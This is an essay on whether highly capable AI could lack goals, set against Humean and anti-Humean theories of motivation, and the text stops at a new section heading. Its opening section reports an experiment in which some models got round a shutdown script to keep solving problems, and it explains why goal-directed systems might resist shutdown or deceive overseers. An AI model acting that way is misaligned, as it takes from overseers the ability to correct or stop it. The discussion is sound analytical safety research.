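# Can highly capable AI be motivationally inert? What the Humean theory of motivation implies

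## What it would mean for a capable machine to want nothing

A route planner such as Google Maps compares the possible routes between two addresses, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. Its task is then finished, whether or not anybody follows the route. A self-driving car can run the same comparison and get the same answer, but it then drives the route, and its task isn't finished until it arrives.

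Part of the debate about safe artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether very powerful systems could be like the planner. Google Maps is good at one thing, but these systems would be good at nearly everything people use their intelligence for, including science and strategy. A system like this would be motivationally inert if it still weren't trying to bring anything about. A related view, usually traced to David Hume, is that knowledge alone never moves anyone to act and that action also requires a desire. If this is true of minds in general, a machine might know a great deal without wanting anything.

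Whether a capable machine could want nothing matters to safety researchers because many of the worrying scenarios about advanced AI start from a machine with a goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the usual argument that staying switched on raises the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so a system with almost any goal is likely to try to avoid being shut down. A system whose goal people would interfere with also has a reason to deceive them about it. Neither argument applies to a system without a goal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this point about Google Maps in a 2012 critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, arguing that the program has no reason to trick its user because it has nothing to gain.

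Goals don't guarantee trouble, and Thorstad thinks the argument above has gaps. A system may have many goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for what people prefer, could outweigh staying on. It is also easy to read too much into the experimental evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown and carried on answering between 88% and 95% of the time. But the researchers had told the models to finish a task and, as Thorstad notes, had given them no reason to think shutdown meant more than an interruption. When a Google DeepMind team told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. The experiment does illustrate that a goal as small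 as finishing a set of problems was enough to make some models resist shutdown, at least while the instructions were unclear.

An inert machine could still do harm. It could be wrong, or a person could use its correct answers to do something terrible. But it would have no reason of its own to work against the people using it.

### Capability, belief, desire and goal

Capability means how well a system solves problems across a range of tasks, whatever moves it to do so. This definition sets motivation aside because some writers include goals in their definition of intelligence. Karnofsky complained about a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which counts a system as an artificial intelligence only if "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Omohundro's definition makes an inert AI a contradiction in terms, which would settle the question without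 any investigation.

A belief is a state that is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is a state that disposes its holder to make the world fit it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat, which can represent the temperature as 60 degrees while aiming at 70. If the room is at 65, the reading of 60 is a mistake and should change. The setting of 70 is not a mistake, and the heating comes on to bring the room up to it. The goal is the outcome the desire is directed at, which for the thermostat is a room at 70 degrees.

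The difference matters much more in a system that can reason about wars. As Chalmers points out, an AI believing that a war has broken out is very different from it having a war as its goal, and a researcher who found only the concept "war" active inside the system could not tell which it was.

None of this implies that the machine feels anything. In everyday speech a desire comes with an urge or a pang, but PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* notes that philosophers often use the word in a technical sense, for any mental state that motivates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats dispositions to act as the only essential part of desire. If Nora wants tea, she is disposed to get some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are a side effect. In the crudest version of the theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act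 so as to bring it about, but this would mean that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter. A better version ties desire to belief by defining it as a disposition to do whatever one *believes* will bring the thing about.

The action-based sense of desire is the one that matters for safety. One rival theory, held by some philosophers, is that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. On that view, a machine without feelings wants nothing, however hard it works to stay switched on, so the word "desire" no longer helps us predict what the machine will do.

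*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on a wide range of philosophical accounts, language agents can have beliefs and desires in this thin sense. Language agents are programs that use a language model to plan and act. The paper concedes one likely exception, the view that a belief must have the same sort of inner workings as a human belief. Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "models" and "goals", which people already attribute to machines without assuming that the machines have minds. Anyone who objects to saying that a thermostat has a "desire" can likewise say that it has a "goal".

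### Two ways of being inert

A system is strongly inert if it has no state that disposes it to bring anything about. A printed tide table is an example. It contains a lot of accurate information about high water but has no disposition to act on it.

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, is a more interesting candidate than a tide table, which nobody would call capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt that kind of model to many tasks. A scientist supplies a description of the molecules, and the model predicts their structure through a long calculation. It is hard to see where a desire would fit into this process, though a determined opponent could say that the model aims to get the structure right.

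A system is weakly inert if it produces answers but has no preference about what happens afterwards. Google Maps is at least weakly inert. One commenter in the online discussion *superintelligence 16 tool ais* suggested that the program does have a goal, which is to arrange the pixels on the screen so that they show the shortest route. On this view, it is indifferent to everything else. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps has no motivations of any kind, which would make it strongly inert. They disagree only about how to describe the program, since they agree about everything it does.

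One of the main current proposals aims for weak inertness. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train a "disinterested" system, which estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no stake in what its estimates bring about. It could predict that forecasting a bank's collapse will cause a run on the bank, and this would give it no reason to bias the forecast in either direction.

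However, the definition covers only what happens after the system answers. A system that wanted its answer to be right, and cared about nothing afterwards, might still have a reason to avoid being switched off before it finished, or to acquire more computers to work with. Bengio and colleagues raise this worry about their own design, noting that a goal of accurate prediction could lead to self-preservation as easily as any other persistent goal. So the planner-like behaviour that makes weak inertness attractive depends on how the system reaches its answers, as well as on its indifference to their effects.

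An AI agent is inert in neither sense. It is a language model combined with software that lets it plan, remember, browse the web and use other programs to pursue a goal the user has typed in. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of Manus, which can search the web, write software and buy things online. If someone asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight to Lisbon and the first website is down, it can try another, and it has not finished until it has the ticket.

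A task-bound goal, one that can direct behaviour only inside one narrow domain, is an awkward middle case between strong and weak inertness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a chess program moves reliably toward checkmate whatever its opponent does, and that we can say this without supposing it "wants" to win. (It does have a desire in the thin sense above, which implies no feeling.) On the board, the program has high goal-directedness, which is the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its selecting actions for their effect on some outcome. That rules out strong inertness. Strictly, the program isn't weakly inert on the board either, because each move is an answer it picks for its effect on what comes next. Off the board, the goal directs nothing. The program will give up its queen to escape mate but will do nothing about a hand reaching for the plug, because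 the plug isn't part of the game.

A chess program is safe because chess is a small domain that doesn't include the plug of the computer running it. A highly capable system would lack this protection even if it were a large collection of task-bound goals, because a domain of "any task that a person can describe in words" includes tasks that involve the system's own plug.

It also matters whether someone is calling a component or the whole system inert. The route planner inside the self-driving car is just as indifferent when it is connected to an engine. The *International AI Safety Report* makes the same distinction between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with an interface and other software. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the predictor and do not stop anybody from building an agent around it.

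### How developers train a language model

Most of the current argument is about language models, which developers train in two main stages. A model begins as a large network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed it an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. At each point in the text the model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training algorithm compares this with the token $x_t$ that really does come next, and computes a penalty, or loss, of

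$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the real token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This training produces capability because a network that has picked up some chemistry can more easily predict a chemistry textbook well. Developers call the result a base model.

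Reinforcement learning comes later and works on what the model itself produces. The model writes an answer, or works through a whole task, and a person or a program scores the result. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect people's preferences, often by way of a second network that has learned to predict how a person would rate each answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks something definite, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the process as a search through possible policies, a policy being a rule for what to do in each situation, for one that maximises the expected sum of future rewards:

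$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The word "reward" is a little misleading, because the reward is a number that the algorithm uses to calculate which way to move the weights, and the model receives nothing that it could enjoy or look forward to.

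The two training stages bear differently on inertness. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the model's guesses cannot change the next word. In reinforcement learning, the score depends on what the output achieves, such as a rater's approval or a working program. Bengio and colleagues suspect that both stages give models goals nobody asked for. Pretraining may do so because a network that imitates human writing may also imitate human drives, and reinforcement learning may do so because it favours outputs for their effects on people. The second suspicion looks stronger because the training procedure itself rewards effects. Still, rewarding an effect in training does not prove that the finished model contains a state aimed at that effect, since the model might have learned a habit that happens to score well.

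### Whether an inert machine is possible, and whether training produces one

People often confuse the question of whether a system can be highly capable and inert at all with the question of whether the usual ways of building capable systems produce inert ones.

In 2012 Karnofsky argued that a highly capable AI could lack goals of its own, and he expected that the ones people built would lack them. His reason was that nearly all existing software could run as a tool that reports its results and leaves people to act on them. Bengio and colleagues also think such an AI is possible, but they think ordinary training tends to introduce goals, so they propose a different kind of training. Others hold that solving hard problems requires goals, so a highly capable AI couldn't lack them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies a claim that often underlies fears of catastrophe,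 that artificial agents tend by default to want things people don't want them to want. That claim is about what people usually build, and it assumes that what they build is an agent.

The two questions need different evidence. Whether beliefs could exist without desires, or could move a machine to act on their own, is largely a philosophical question, while experiments are needed to find out what months of reinforcement learning do to a particular network. An inert machine may still be possible by some other route even if a laboratory finds that its chatbot pursues goals. Even if a philosopher shows that knowledge never entails desire, developers may go on producing the two together, because the training that makes a model useful also gives it things to pursue. The only inference from one question to the other is that if capability without goals is impossible, no training method will produce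 it.

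## How belief and desire combine to produce action

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that knowledge alone never moves anyone to act. He rejected the still-familiar view that reason and passion fight for control of a person, who behaves well when reason wins. He used "reason" to mean the discovery of what is true or false, and "passion" to mean a broad family of states that includes desires, aversions and emotions.

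### Hume's arguments

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. One is about abstract relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and the other is about causes and effects, which people learn from experience. Mathematics alone doesn't move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt, so the arithmetic affects what he does only through what he learns from it about causes and effects.

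Reasoning about causes and effects doesn't motivate action by itself either. Suppose someone wants a fruit on a high branch, works out that a ladder would reach it, and goes to the shed to fetch one. His reasoning explains why he goes to the shed and not somewhere else. But the prospect of eating the fruit moved him to act, and he came to want the ladder because he wanted the fruit. Someone who didn't care about the fruit could know just as much about ladders and stay where he was.

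Hume infers that reason can't stop anyone from acting on a desire. Only an opposing impulse can stop an impulse to act, and if reason could produce one, it could also move a person to act when nothing opposed it. This is why he says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

So far the argument relies on the reader's own experience of wanting things. Someone who thinks that a belief about duty can move people by itself won't accept this starting point, on which the rest depends. Hume also has an argument from truth, which doesn't rely on experience in the same way. A belief is a kind of copy, and is true if it matches the thing it copies, but a passion isn't a copy of anything. Hume wrote that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Something that copies nothing can't be false, so it can't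 conflict with reason. This is why he could say that it isn't against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume repeats the argument and concludes that reason is "perfectly inert". He allows that a desire can be unreasonable in a loose sense, when it comes with a mistaken judgement. A man may want a fruit because he wrongly thinks it is delicious, or he may choose a way of getting it that won't work. In both cases the fault lies in the judgement, and once he recognises the mistake, he stops wanting the fruit or the useless method.

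The argument from truth is weak in two ways. The comparison between passions and height is a poor one, because people are usually angry at someone and a desire for fruit is about fruit. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise, because even if a passion can't be true or false, discovering a truth might still cause one. Bad news can bring on a headache, for example, though a headache is neither true nor false. Hume accepts that reasoning can excite a passion when people learn through it that something they would like exists. He would presumably add that they were already inclined to like it. Philosophers still disagree about whether such an inclination counts as a desire.

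One objection is that people often act on cool judgement without feeling any passion. Hume replies that some desires are calm. His examples include the love of life and kindness to children, which usually cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason and know them mainly by their effects. Calm desires fit the thin sense of "desire", which doesn't require feeling. But they also make the theory hard to test, because a Humean who finds no sign of a desire can always say it was a calm one.

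Hume used this account of motivation to argue that morality doesn't come from reason, since moral convictions affect what people do and reason alone can't. His reply to some of his opponents is also directly relevant to machines. They held that the truths of right and wrong would bind every rational mind, including God's. Hume replied that a mind could know what is virtuous without conforming its will to it. People learn what causes what only from experience, so nobody can prove in advance that a moral truth would move every mind that grasped it.

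### The two claims in the modern theory

Philosophers now use "the Humean theory of motivation" for a family of views that may not match Hume's exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the theory as probably still the dominant one. It is best to split it into two claims:

- The action claim: every action needs a desire as well as a means-end belief, which is a belief that doing one thing will bring about another (or will amount to doing it).
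- The separability claim: beliefs and desires are separable, so that no belief necessitates a desire.

The encyclopedia's example is a person who believes that an antibiotic will cure an infection. Suppose this person, Ruth, also believes she has the infection. According to the action claim, these beliefs aren't enough to make her take the pill. She must also want something she thinks the pill will get her, such as being well or fit to travel on Saturday. According to the separability claim, another patient, Tom, could share all of Ruth's beliefs about infections and antibiotics and have no desire to be cured. Tom would be unusual, and perhaps depressed, but he wouldn't be making a medical mistake.

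One can accept the action claim and reject separability. Suppose that believing you ought to look after your health always came with a desire to do so. Ruth would still need a desire before she took the pill, but her belief would guarantee that she had one. The reverse is also possible. Perhaps Ruth's belief could lead her to the medicine cabinet without any desire, while Tom had the same belief and stayed in bed. That would refute the action claim without showing that any belief necessitates a desire.

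The action claim implies that a system with no desires won't act, but it leaves open whether a system could learn a great deal and still have no desires. If separability is false, a machine might come to want things simply by learning enough, even if the action claim is true.

According to the separability claim, a belief does not necessitate a desire, but it may still cause one. Learning about a famine, for example, makes many people want to send money. A common argument for the claim is that people who share a belief often behave differently. Two people may both believe that they have a duty to contribute to famine relief, but only one of them feels any inclination to write a cheque to Oxfam. Opponents reply that the two must differ in some other belief, or that the one who feels no inclination has a stronger competing motive. This reply is hard to rule out because no two people share all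 their beliefs.

### Smith's argument from goals

Michael Smith, who taught for many years at Princeton, tried to defend the Humean theory without relying on cases like this. His argument starts from what it is to have a goal. In outline, Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues as follows:

1. To be motivated to do something is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
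3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.
4. Therefore, to be motivated to do something is, among other things, to have a desire.

The first premise is that if Ruth takes the antibiotic on purpose, she is trying to achieve something. If somebody hid the pill in her sandwich, she would swallow it without any motive for doing so. The second premise is that her goal of being well is a different kind of state from a report on her health, so the fact that she is ill doesn't make it mistaken. The third premise is that this kind of state is what we ordinarily call a desire.

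The talk of fitting comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) discusses her 1957 example, in which a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't put it right by changing the list. But if he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. The list and the record could contain the same words, so they must differ in their relation to the shopping. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and a belief is like the detective's record while a desire is like the shopping list.

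One objection is that direction of fit is only a metaphor. Philosophers often explain it by saying that beliefs "aim" to match the world and desires "aim" to change it, but a brain state doesn't literally aim at anything. The metaphor doesn't help anyone work out whether a particular state in a brain or a computer is a belief or a desire.

Smith replies by replacing the aims with dispositions. When a person has a perception with the content that a statement $p$ is false, a belief that $p$ tends to disappear, whereas a desire that $p$ tends to stay and disposes her to make $p$ true. For example, suppose Ruth believes that her infection has gone and also wants it to be gone. When her fever returns, the belief tends to disappear, but the desire remains and disposes her to go back to the doctor. The test refers only to how states behave, so it can apply to a machine. By this test, a thermostat's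 temperature reading counts as a belief and its setting as a desire.

Sobel and Copp think the test fails, mainly because of how it uses perception. If a perception counts only when the person believes what she perceives, Smith is using belief to explain what belief is. If a mere appearance is enough, the test misclassifies some beliefs. A driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. No appearance will shake someone's belief that 2 + 2 = 4. Some desires also fail the test. Sobel and Copp imagine a fan who roots for the San Francisco 49ers only while they are doing well, so her desire for them to win disappears when she sees them losing.

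Attempts to patch the test raise problems of their own. Smith could require the person to treat the appearance as evidence, but that is itself a kind of believing. Other philosophers prefer to define direction of fit by what *ought* to happen. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) does this after raising a standard objection to Smith's analysis. On a simple version of this approach, a person ought to believe that $p$ only if $p$ is true, while it can be fine to desire $p$ when $p$ is false. Sobel and Copp object that this assumes the difference it was supposed to explain, namely that beliefs can be true whereas desires can only be satisfied.

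These are good objections to the test as a definition of belief and desire, but they weaken Smith's argument less. His argument mainly needs the last part of the test, that someone with a goal is in a state that disposes her to bring it about. Sue's desire is fickle, but while it lasts she is disposed to cheer. If "desire" just means a state that disposes its holder to make the world fit it, the third premise is true almost by definition.

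Several critics have accused Humeans of switching between two senses of "desire", a complaint that Sinhababu (2009) takes seriously in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*. In the broad sense, a desire is any state that can cause action when combined with a means-end belief. The claim that action requires desire is then true, but hardly anyone needs to deny it. If a desire has to be something richer, the claim is interesting but might be false.

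If "desire" is meant in the thin sense, Smith's argument also leaves open where desires come from. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, points out that a person might come to believe she ought to help somebody, acquire a desire to help because of that belief, and then act on the desire. This is consistent with Smith's argument, because she has a goal and therefore a desire. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith in the same volume of *Mind*, had already objected that his paper missed the central issue between Humeans and anti-Humeans.

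Direction of fit shows that believing something is different from desiring it, but it doesn't establish separability, since some beliefs might still bring desires with them. A single state that was both a belief that $p$ and a desire that $p$ looks incoherent, because it would have to both disappear and persist in response to evidence that $p$ is false. But the belief and the desire needn't have the same content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an anti-Humean can say that a virtuous person has a single state that is both a belief that suffering *ought to be relieved* and a desire that it *be relieved*. Seeing that people are still suffering counts against neither the belief nor the desire.

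### Sinhababu's stronger version

Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, closes part of this gap by adding a claim about reasoning. The first half of his theory, which is close to the action claim, holds that action requires a desire, and that it requires no mental states beyond a desire and a means-end belief. The second half, which he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", holds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is a desire, so reasoning from beliefs alone never produces a new desire. Sinhababu argues that without this addition, reason would look more like the master of the passions than their slave, because it could produce new desires without drawing on existing ones.

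Sinhababu later gave a more exact rule. Reasoning creates a desire for $M$ if and only if it combines a desire for $E$ with a belief that $M$ would make $E$ more likely, and it removes the desire for $M$ if and only if it breaks up such a combination. For example, if Ruth wants to be well ($E$) and believes taking an antibiotic ($M$) would make this more likely, she comes to want to take it. If her doctor then tells her the infection is viral, which antibiotics don't treat, she stops wanting to take it but still wants to be well. How strongly she is motivated depends on how much she wants to be well and how likely she thinks the antibiotic is to work.

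Sinhababu's rule covers only changes produced by reasoning. People also acquire desires by getting hungry or forming habits, and May adds that a Humean could attribute a new desire to a hammer blow to the head. Training a neural network looks more like these causes than like reasoning, since an algorithm adjusts the weights and the network doesn't arrive at the change by inference. A machine could therefore gain desires during training without violating the rule.

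Smith doesn't accept the rule. He thinks deliberation can change even intrinsic desires (desires for something for its own sake), according to a review of Sinhababu's later book, *Humean Nature*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Sinhababu regards this as "treachery" from someone who calls himself a Humean.

Sinhababu's main argument is that his theory is simpler than its rivals. His test case is a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers the next morning. Friends invite him to a party, but he stays behind to grade, saying he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle think cases like this show that obligation can move people without a desire. Sinhababu answers that the teacher is acting on an aversion. Positive desires bring delight or disappointment, while aversions bring relief or anxiety. The teacher would be disappointed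 to miss the party, but he would dread facing his students with nothing to hand back. Everyone already needs aversions to explain why people move away from a swarm of bees, so the Humean doesn't have to add a special force of obligation.

A steadier teacher might never seriously consider the party and feel no dread. Sinhababu explains this by building on Hume's calm passions. Vivid images make desires more intense, and a reliable person doesn't picture himself letting his students down. Similarly, someone offered \$100 to jump out of a fourth-storey window would refuse without imagining the fall. If a billionaire offered to give Doctors Without Borders \$100 million for the same jump, the person might have to think about it, and the fear would become much stronger. This partly answers the worry that calm desires are untestable, because it predicts when a calm desire should stop being calm.

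May isn't persuaded by the appeal to simplicity. Psychologists have tended to discover more parts in the mind over time (they now distinguish several kinds of memory, for instance), so there is little reason to expect the simplest theory of motivation to be right. It also isn't clear that the Humean theory is much simpler. Both sides agree that a belief can lead to a new desire, but they disagree about whether this always requires an earlier desire. May has the stronger argument. Sinhababu shows that a desire could explain the teacher's actions and feelings, but a belief could still have produced that desire.

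Sinhababu defends the Humean theory only for human beings. Some Humeans think it is true of every possible agent, but he believes it isn't a necessary truth. Much of his evidence is also about how decisions feel, and a machine may not feel anything, so a machine might work differently even if he is right about people. The separability claim, by contrast, concerns every possible mind, but it allows that a belief might sometimes produce a desire.

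### What moves people and what they have reason to do

Philosophers use "reason" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Motivating reasons are considerations that explain an action, and normative reasons are considerations that count in favour of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Galahad sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans, believes they are evil and wants to destroy them. This explains his action without justifying it. Someone who isn't wicked can also have a motivating reason without a normative one. In an example discussed in Smith's *Reason and Desire* (1988), a person wants to drink what is in a bottle because he thinks it is gin, when it is really petrol. His desire and belief explain why he tries to drink it, but he has no good reason to drink petrol.

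The Humean theory of motivation is about what explains actions. A separate Humean theory, of normative reasons, holds that a person's reasons depend on what she desires or cares about. On this view, Ruth has a reason to take the antibiotic because she wants to be well, and Tom has none because he wants nothing it would bring him. *What's Special about Humeanism* attributes much of this second theory's appeal to the thought that reasons should be able to motivate people, as desires obviously can.

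Accepting one theory doesn't commit anyone to the other. Someone can believe that Galahad acts on a desire, like everybody else, and also that he has an excellent reason to stop, whatever he wants. Smith holds roughly this position, since he is a Humean about motivation but not about rationality. Conversely, someone can hold that Ruth has a reason to take the pill only because she wants to be well, but that her belief that she has this reason could by itself motivate her to go to the pharmacy.

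People confuse the Humean theory of motivation with the Humean theory of reasons partly because of the philosopher Bernard Williams, who famously argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could be motivated to do it. If motivation must also start from desires she already has, then her reasons depend on those desires. But that conclusion needs both premises. Smith thinks deliberation can produce new intrinsic desires. Someone who shares that view can agree with Williams and still hold that a person has reasons which none of her present desires support.

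Hume's own views give little support to the Humean theory of normative reasons. He said it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but he didn't say that a person with this preference has a good reason to destroy the world. In his view, actions can deserve praise or blame but can't be reasonable or unreasonable.

The distinction between having a normative reason and being motivated also applies to machines. Suppose a philosopher proved that any intelligent being has a normative reason to be kind, and a machine followed the proof and accepted it. That would not settle whether the machine would be motivated to do anything kind. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a machine's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, is likewise about which goals a machine could have, not which goals it ought to have.

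## How belief or reason might motivate by itself

In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie described an extreme alternative to Hume, which he found in Plato. The rulers in Plato's *Republic* learn what goodness is, and this knowledge makes them pursue it whatever else they want, so Plato thinks they can safely hold unlimited power. Mackie argued that objective values, if they existed, would have to motivate people in this way. He thought such values would be unlike anything else in the world, and concluded that none exist.

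According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now reject the idea that moral knowledge always overrides opposing desires. Today's anti-Humeans claim only that a belief or reasoning can give someone *some* motivation without relying on a desire they already had. Suppose Maya believes that she ought to keep her promise to help a friend move house. Some anti-Humeans think this belief can motivate her directly. If so, the action claim is false, because Maya can act without a desire. Others think the belief produces a desire to help, which then motivates her in the ordinary way. May (2012) points out in *Moral psychology, empirical work in* that anti-Humeans often accept that a desire comes before every normal action, but deny that a desire must also come before the belief about what one ought to do.

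If Maya's belief guarantees the desire, the separability claim is false. If it produces the desire only when she is thinking rationally, the claim may still be true. The anti-Humean then rejects only Sinhababu's rule that reasoning never creates a new desire without starting from an old one.

### Nagel on prudence

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepted that a person who acts on purpose always has a desire to do what she does, but he denied that the desire always explains the action. His argument depends on the distinction between unmotivated and motivated desires, which *Why Cannot My Beliefs Fit?* (Wiest, 2007) calls key. Hunger is unmotivated, since it simply comes over people. A desire is motivated if a person has it because of something she has considered, as when she wants to go to the shop because she has noticed that the fridge is empty.

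A Humean will say that the desire to go to the shop comes from a desire for food. Nagel's main counterexample is prudence. Suppose Priya will be living in Rome next year and starts learning Italian now. Next year she will badly want to talk to her neighbours, but now she would rather watch television. A Humean can suppose that she has a present desire for her future desires to be satisfied. Nagel objects that, on this account, someone without that present desire could foresee that she would be lonely in Rome, do nothing about it and make no mistake. He thinks she would be making a mistake, because she would be treating her future as less real than her present. In his view, recognising that she will have a reason to speak Italian gives Priya a reason to learn it now and can move her to do so. Her desire to learn Italian is then a result of being moved. Nagel argued for altruism in a similar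 way, with other people in place of one's future self.

The Humean can agree that it is irrational not to care about one's future, since this is a claim about what people have reason to do. Caring about the future can still be a desire. People with the same beliefs about next year differ a great deal in how much they care about it, and Hume counted the love of life among the calm desires. So prudence doesn't refute the Humean theory, although Priya's desire, like that of the teacher who stayed in to grade papers, may have come from a belief.

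### McDowell and besires

John McDowell argued in two papers, published in 1978 and 1979, that moral motivation comes from how a virtuous person sees a situation. Suppose a newcomer is standing alone at a party. The host and one of the guests could both report that the newcomer is shy, knows nobody and keeps looking at his phone, but only the host goes over to him. A Humean would say that the host has a desire the guest lacks. McDowell would say that the host has noticed, and the guest has missed, that the newcomer's loneliness is a reason to go and talk to him. What the host has noticed is like a belief, because he can be right or wrong about it. But on McDowell's view, nobody could fully share the host's view of the situation without being motivated by it. The host may not even be tempted to stay in an interesting conversation, because he no longer sees it as a reason to stay.

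McDowell's view is hard to refute with ordinary cases of people who fail to do what they think they should. If the guest says "I suppose I ought to talk to him" and doesn't move, McDowell can reply that she hasn't fully understood what she is saying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of view holds that a belief necessarily motivates only if it belongs to a wider understanding of how to live.

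Humeans think the host's way of seeing the party has two parts, a belief that the newcomer is lonely and a concern for him that makes his loneliness stand out. This split is appealing because a confidence trickster may be better than the host at spotting lonely people, but he approaches them to get their money. McDowell would say that the trickster doesn't see loneliness as calling for kindness. That is true, but seeing it that way is hard to tell apart from wanting to be kind. McDowell's position is also as hard to test as Hume's claim about calm desires, because whenever someone isn't moved, McDowell can say that she didn't see clearly.

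In 1986 J. E. J. Altham gave the name "besire" to a single state that is both a belief and a desire. The host's view of the newcomer would be an example. The idea is coherent because the state can be a belief that the newcomer ought to have company and a desire that he have it. PhilPapers describes besire theorists as holding that beliefs, especially moral ones, are *sometimes* motivational states, which is a modest claim. Smith objects that a besire would have to be a single state, yet it always seems possible for someone to keep the belief and lose the desire. Edwards replies for the besire theorist in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory* that critics need to distinguish several kinds of besire before they can assess the theory. The most important distinction here is between a state that cannot exist without motivating and one that motivates unless something interferes.

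### Scanlon and Dancy on reasons

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argued that desires play a smaller part in motivation than people think, even in simple cases. A thirsty man has a dry throat, believes that a glass of water would feel good and takes this to be a reason to drink. Scanlon thinks that this judgement about the reason motivates the man, without a further push from a desire. He also uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good about having radios on. Scanlon concludes that such a disposition alone doesn't give the man a reason to turn on a radio, and that ordinary desires must also involve seeing a reason to act.

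The example is a good objection to the Humean theory of normative reasons, since the man's urge doesn't seem to justify anything, but it does little to undermine the Humean theory of motivation. The man desires, in the thin sense, to turn on the radios, and he does so despite having no good reason to. A machine with the same disposition would do the same.

Jonathan Dancy, in *Moral Reasons* (1993), went further and proposed that two beliefs are enough to motivate an action. One is about how things are, and the other is about how they would be if the person acted. When Ruth takes her antibiotic, she believes she is ill and that the pill would make her well, and the difference between the two motivates her. Dancy agrees that she wants to take the pill, but he thinks this just means that she is motivated to take it.

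But a difference between two states of affairs doesn't favour either of them. Ruth also believes that her house is standing and that it would burn down if she dropped a match on the sofa, but this doesn't move her to drop one. Dancy could add a third belief, that being well would be better than being ill. Most anti-Humeans do give a special role to beliefs about what is good, right or reasonable. Bromwich is an exception, arguing that *all* beliefs can motivate without an independent desire. Bromwich therefore doesn't have to explain what is special about moral beliefs, but does have to explain why so many other beliefs don't move people to act.

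Anti-Humeans often appeal to what people say about their own actions. Someone who resists a strong temptation will usually say that he did what he believed was right, and won't mention a desire. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau adds the case of a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer. She goes to law school, finds that the work doesn't interest her, and drops out after a summer job shows her that she loves carpentry. Shafer-Landau thinks she never wanted to be a lawyer, so her false belief that she did must have led her to law school. But several desires could have led her there. She may have wanted to please her parents or earn a lawyer's salary, or she may really have wanted to be a lawyer until she found out what it involved. Her story also illustrates that people are unreliable about their own motives.

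A better argument is that motivation follows changes of mind about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical woman, Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic until a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting. Humeans can explain this by saying that Jones has a standing desire to do what is right and has changed her mind about what that is. Smith, although he is a Humean about motivation, finds this explanation unattractive. He thinks good people care directly about things like justice and the welfare of those they love, and that caring only about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, is a "fetish". Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire to be moral can lead someone to care about other people directly, and that this concern can then survive without the desire. If she is right, Jones's change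 of behaviour fits either theory.

### Korsgaard on scepticism about practical reason

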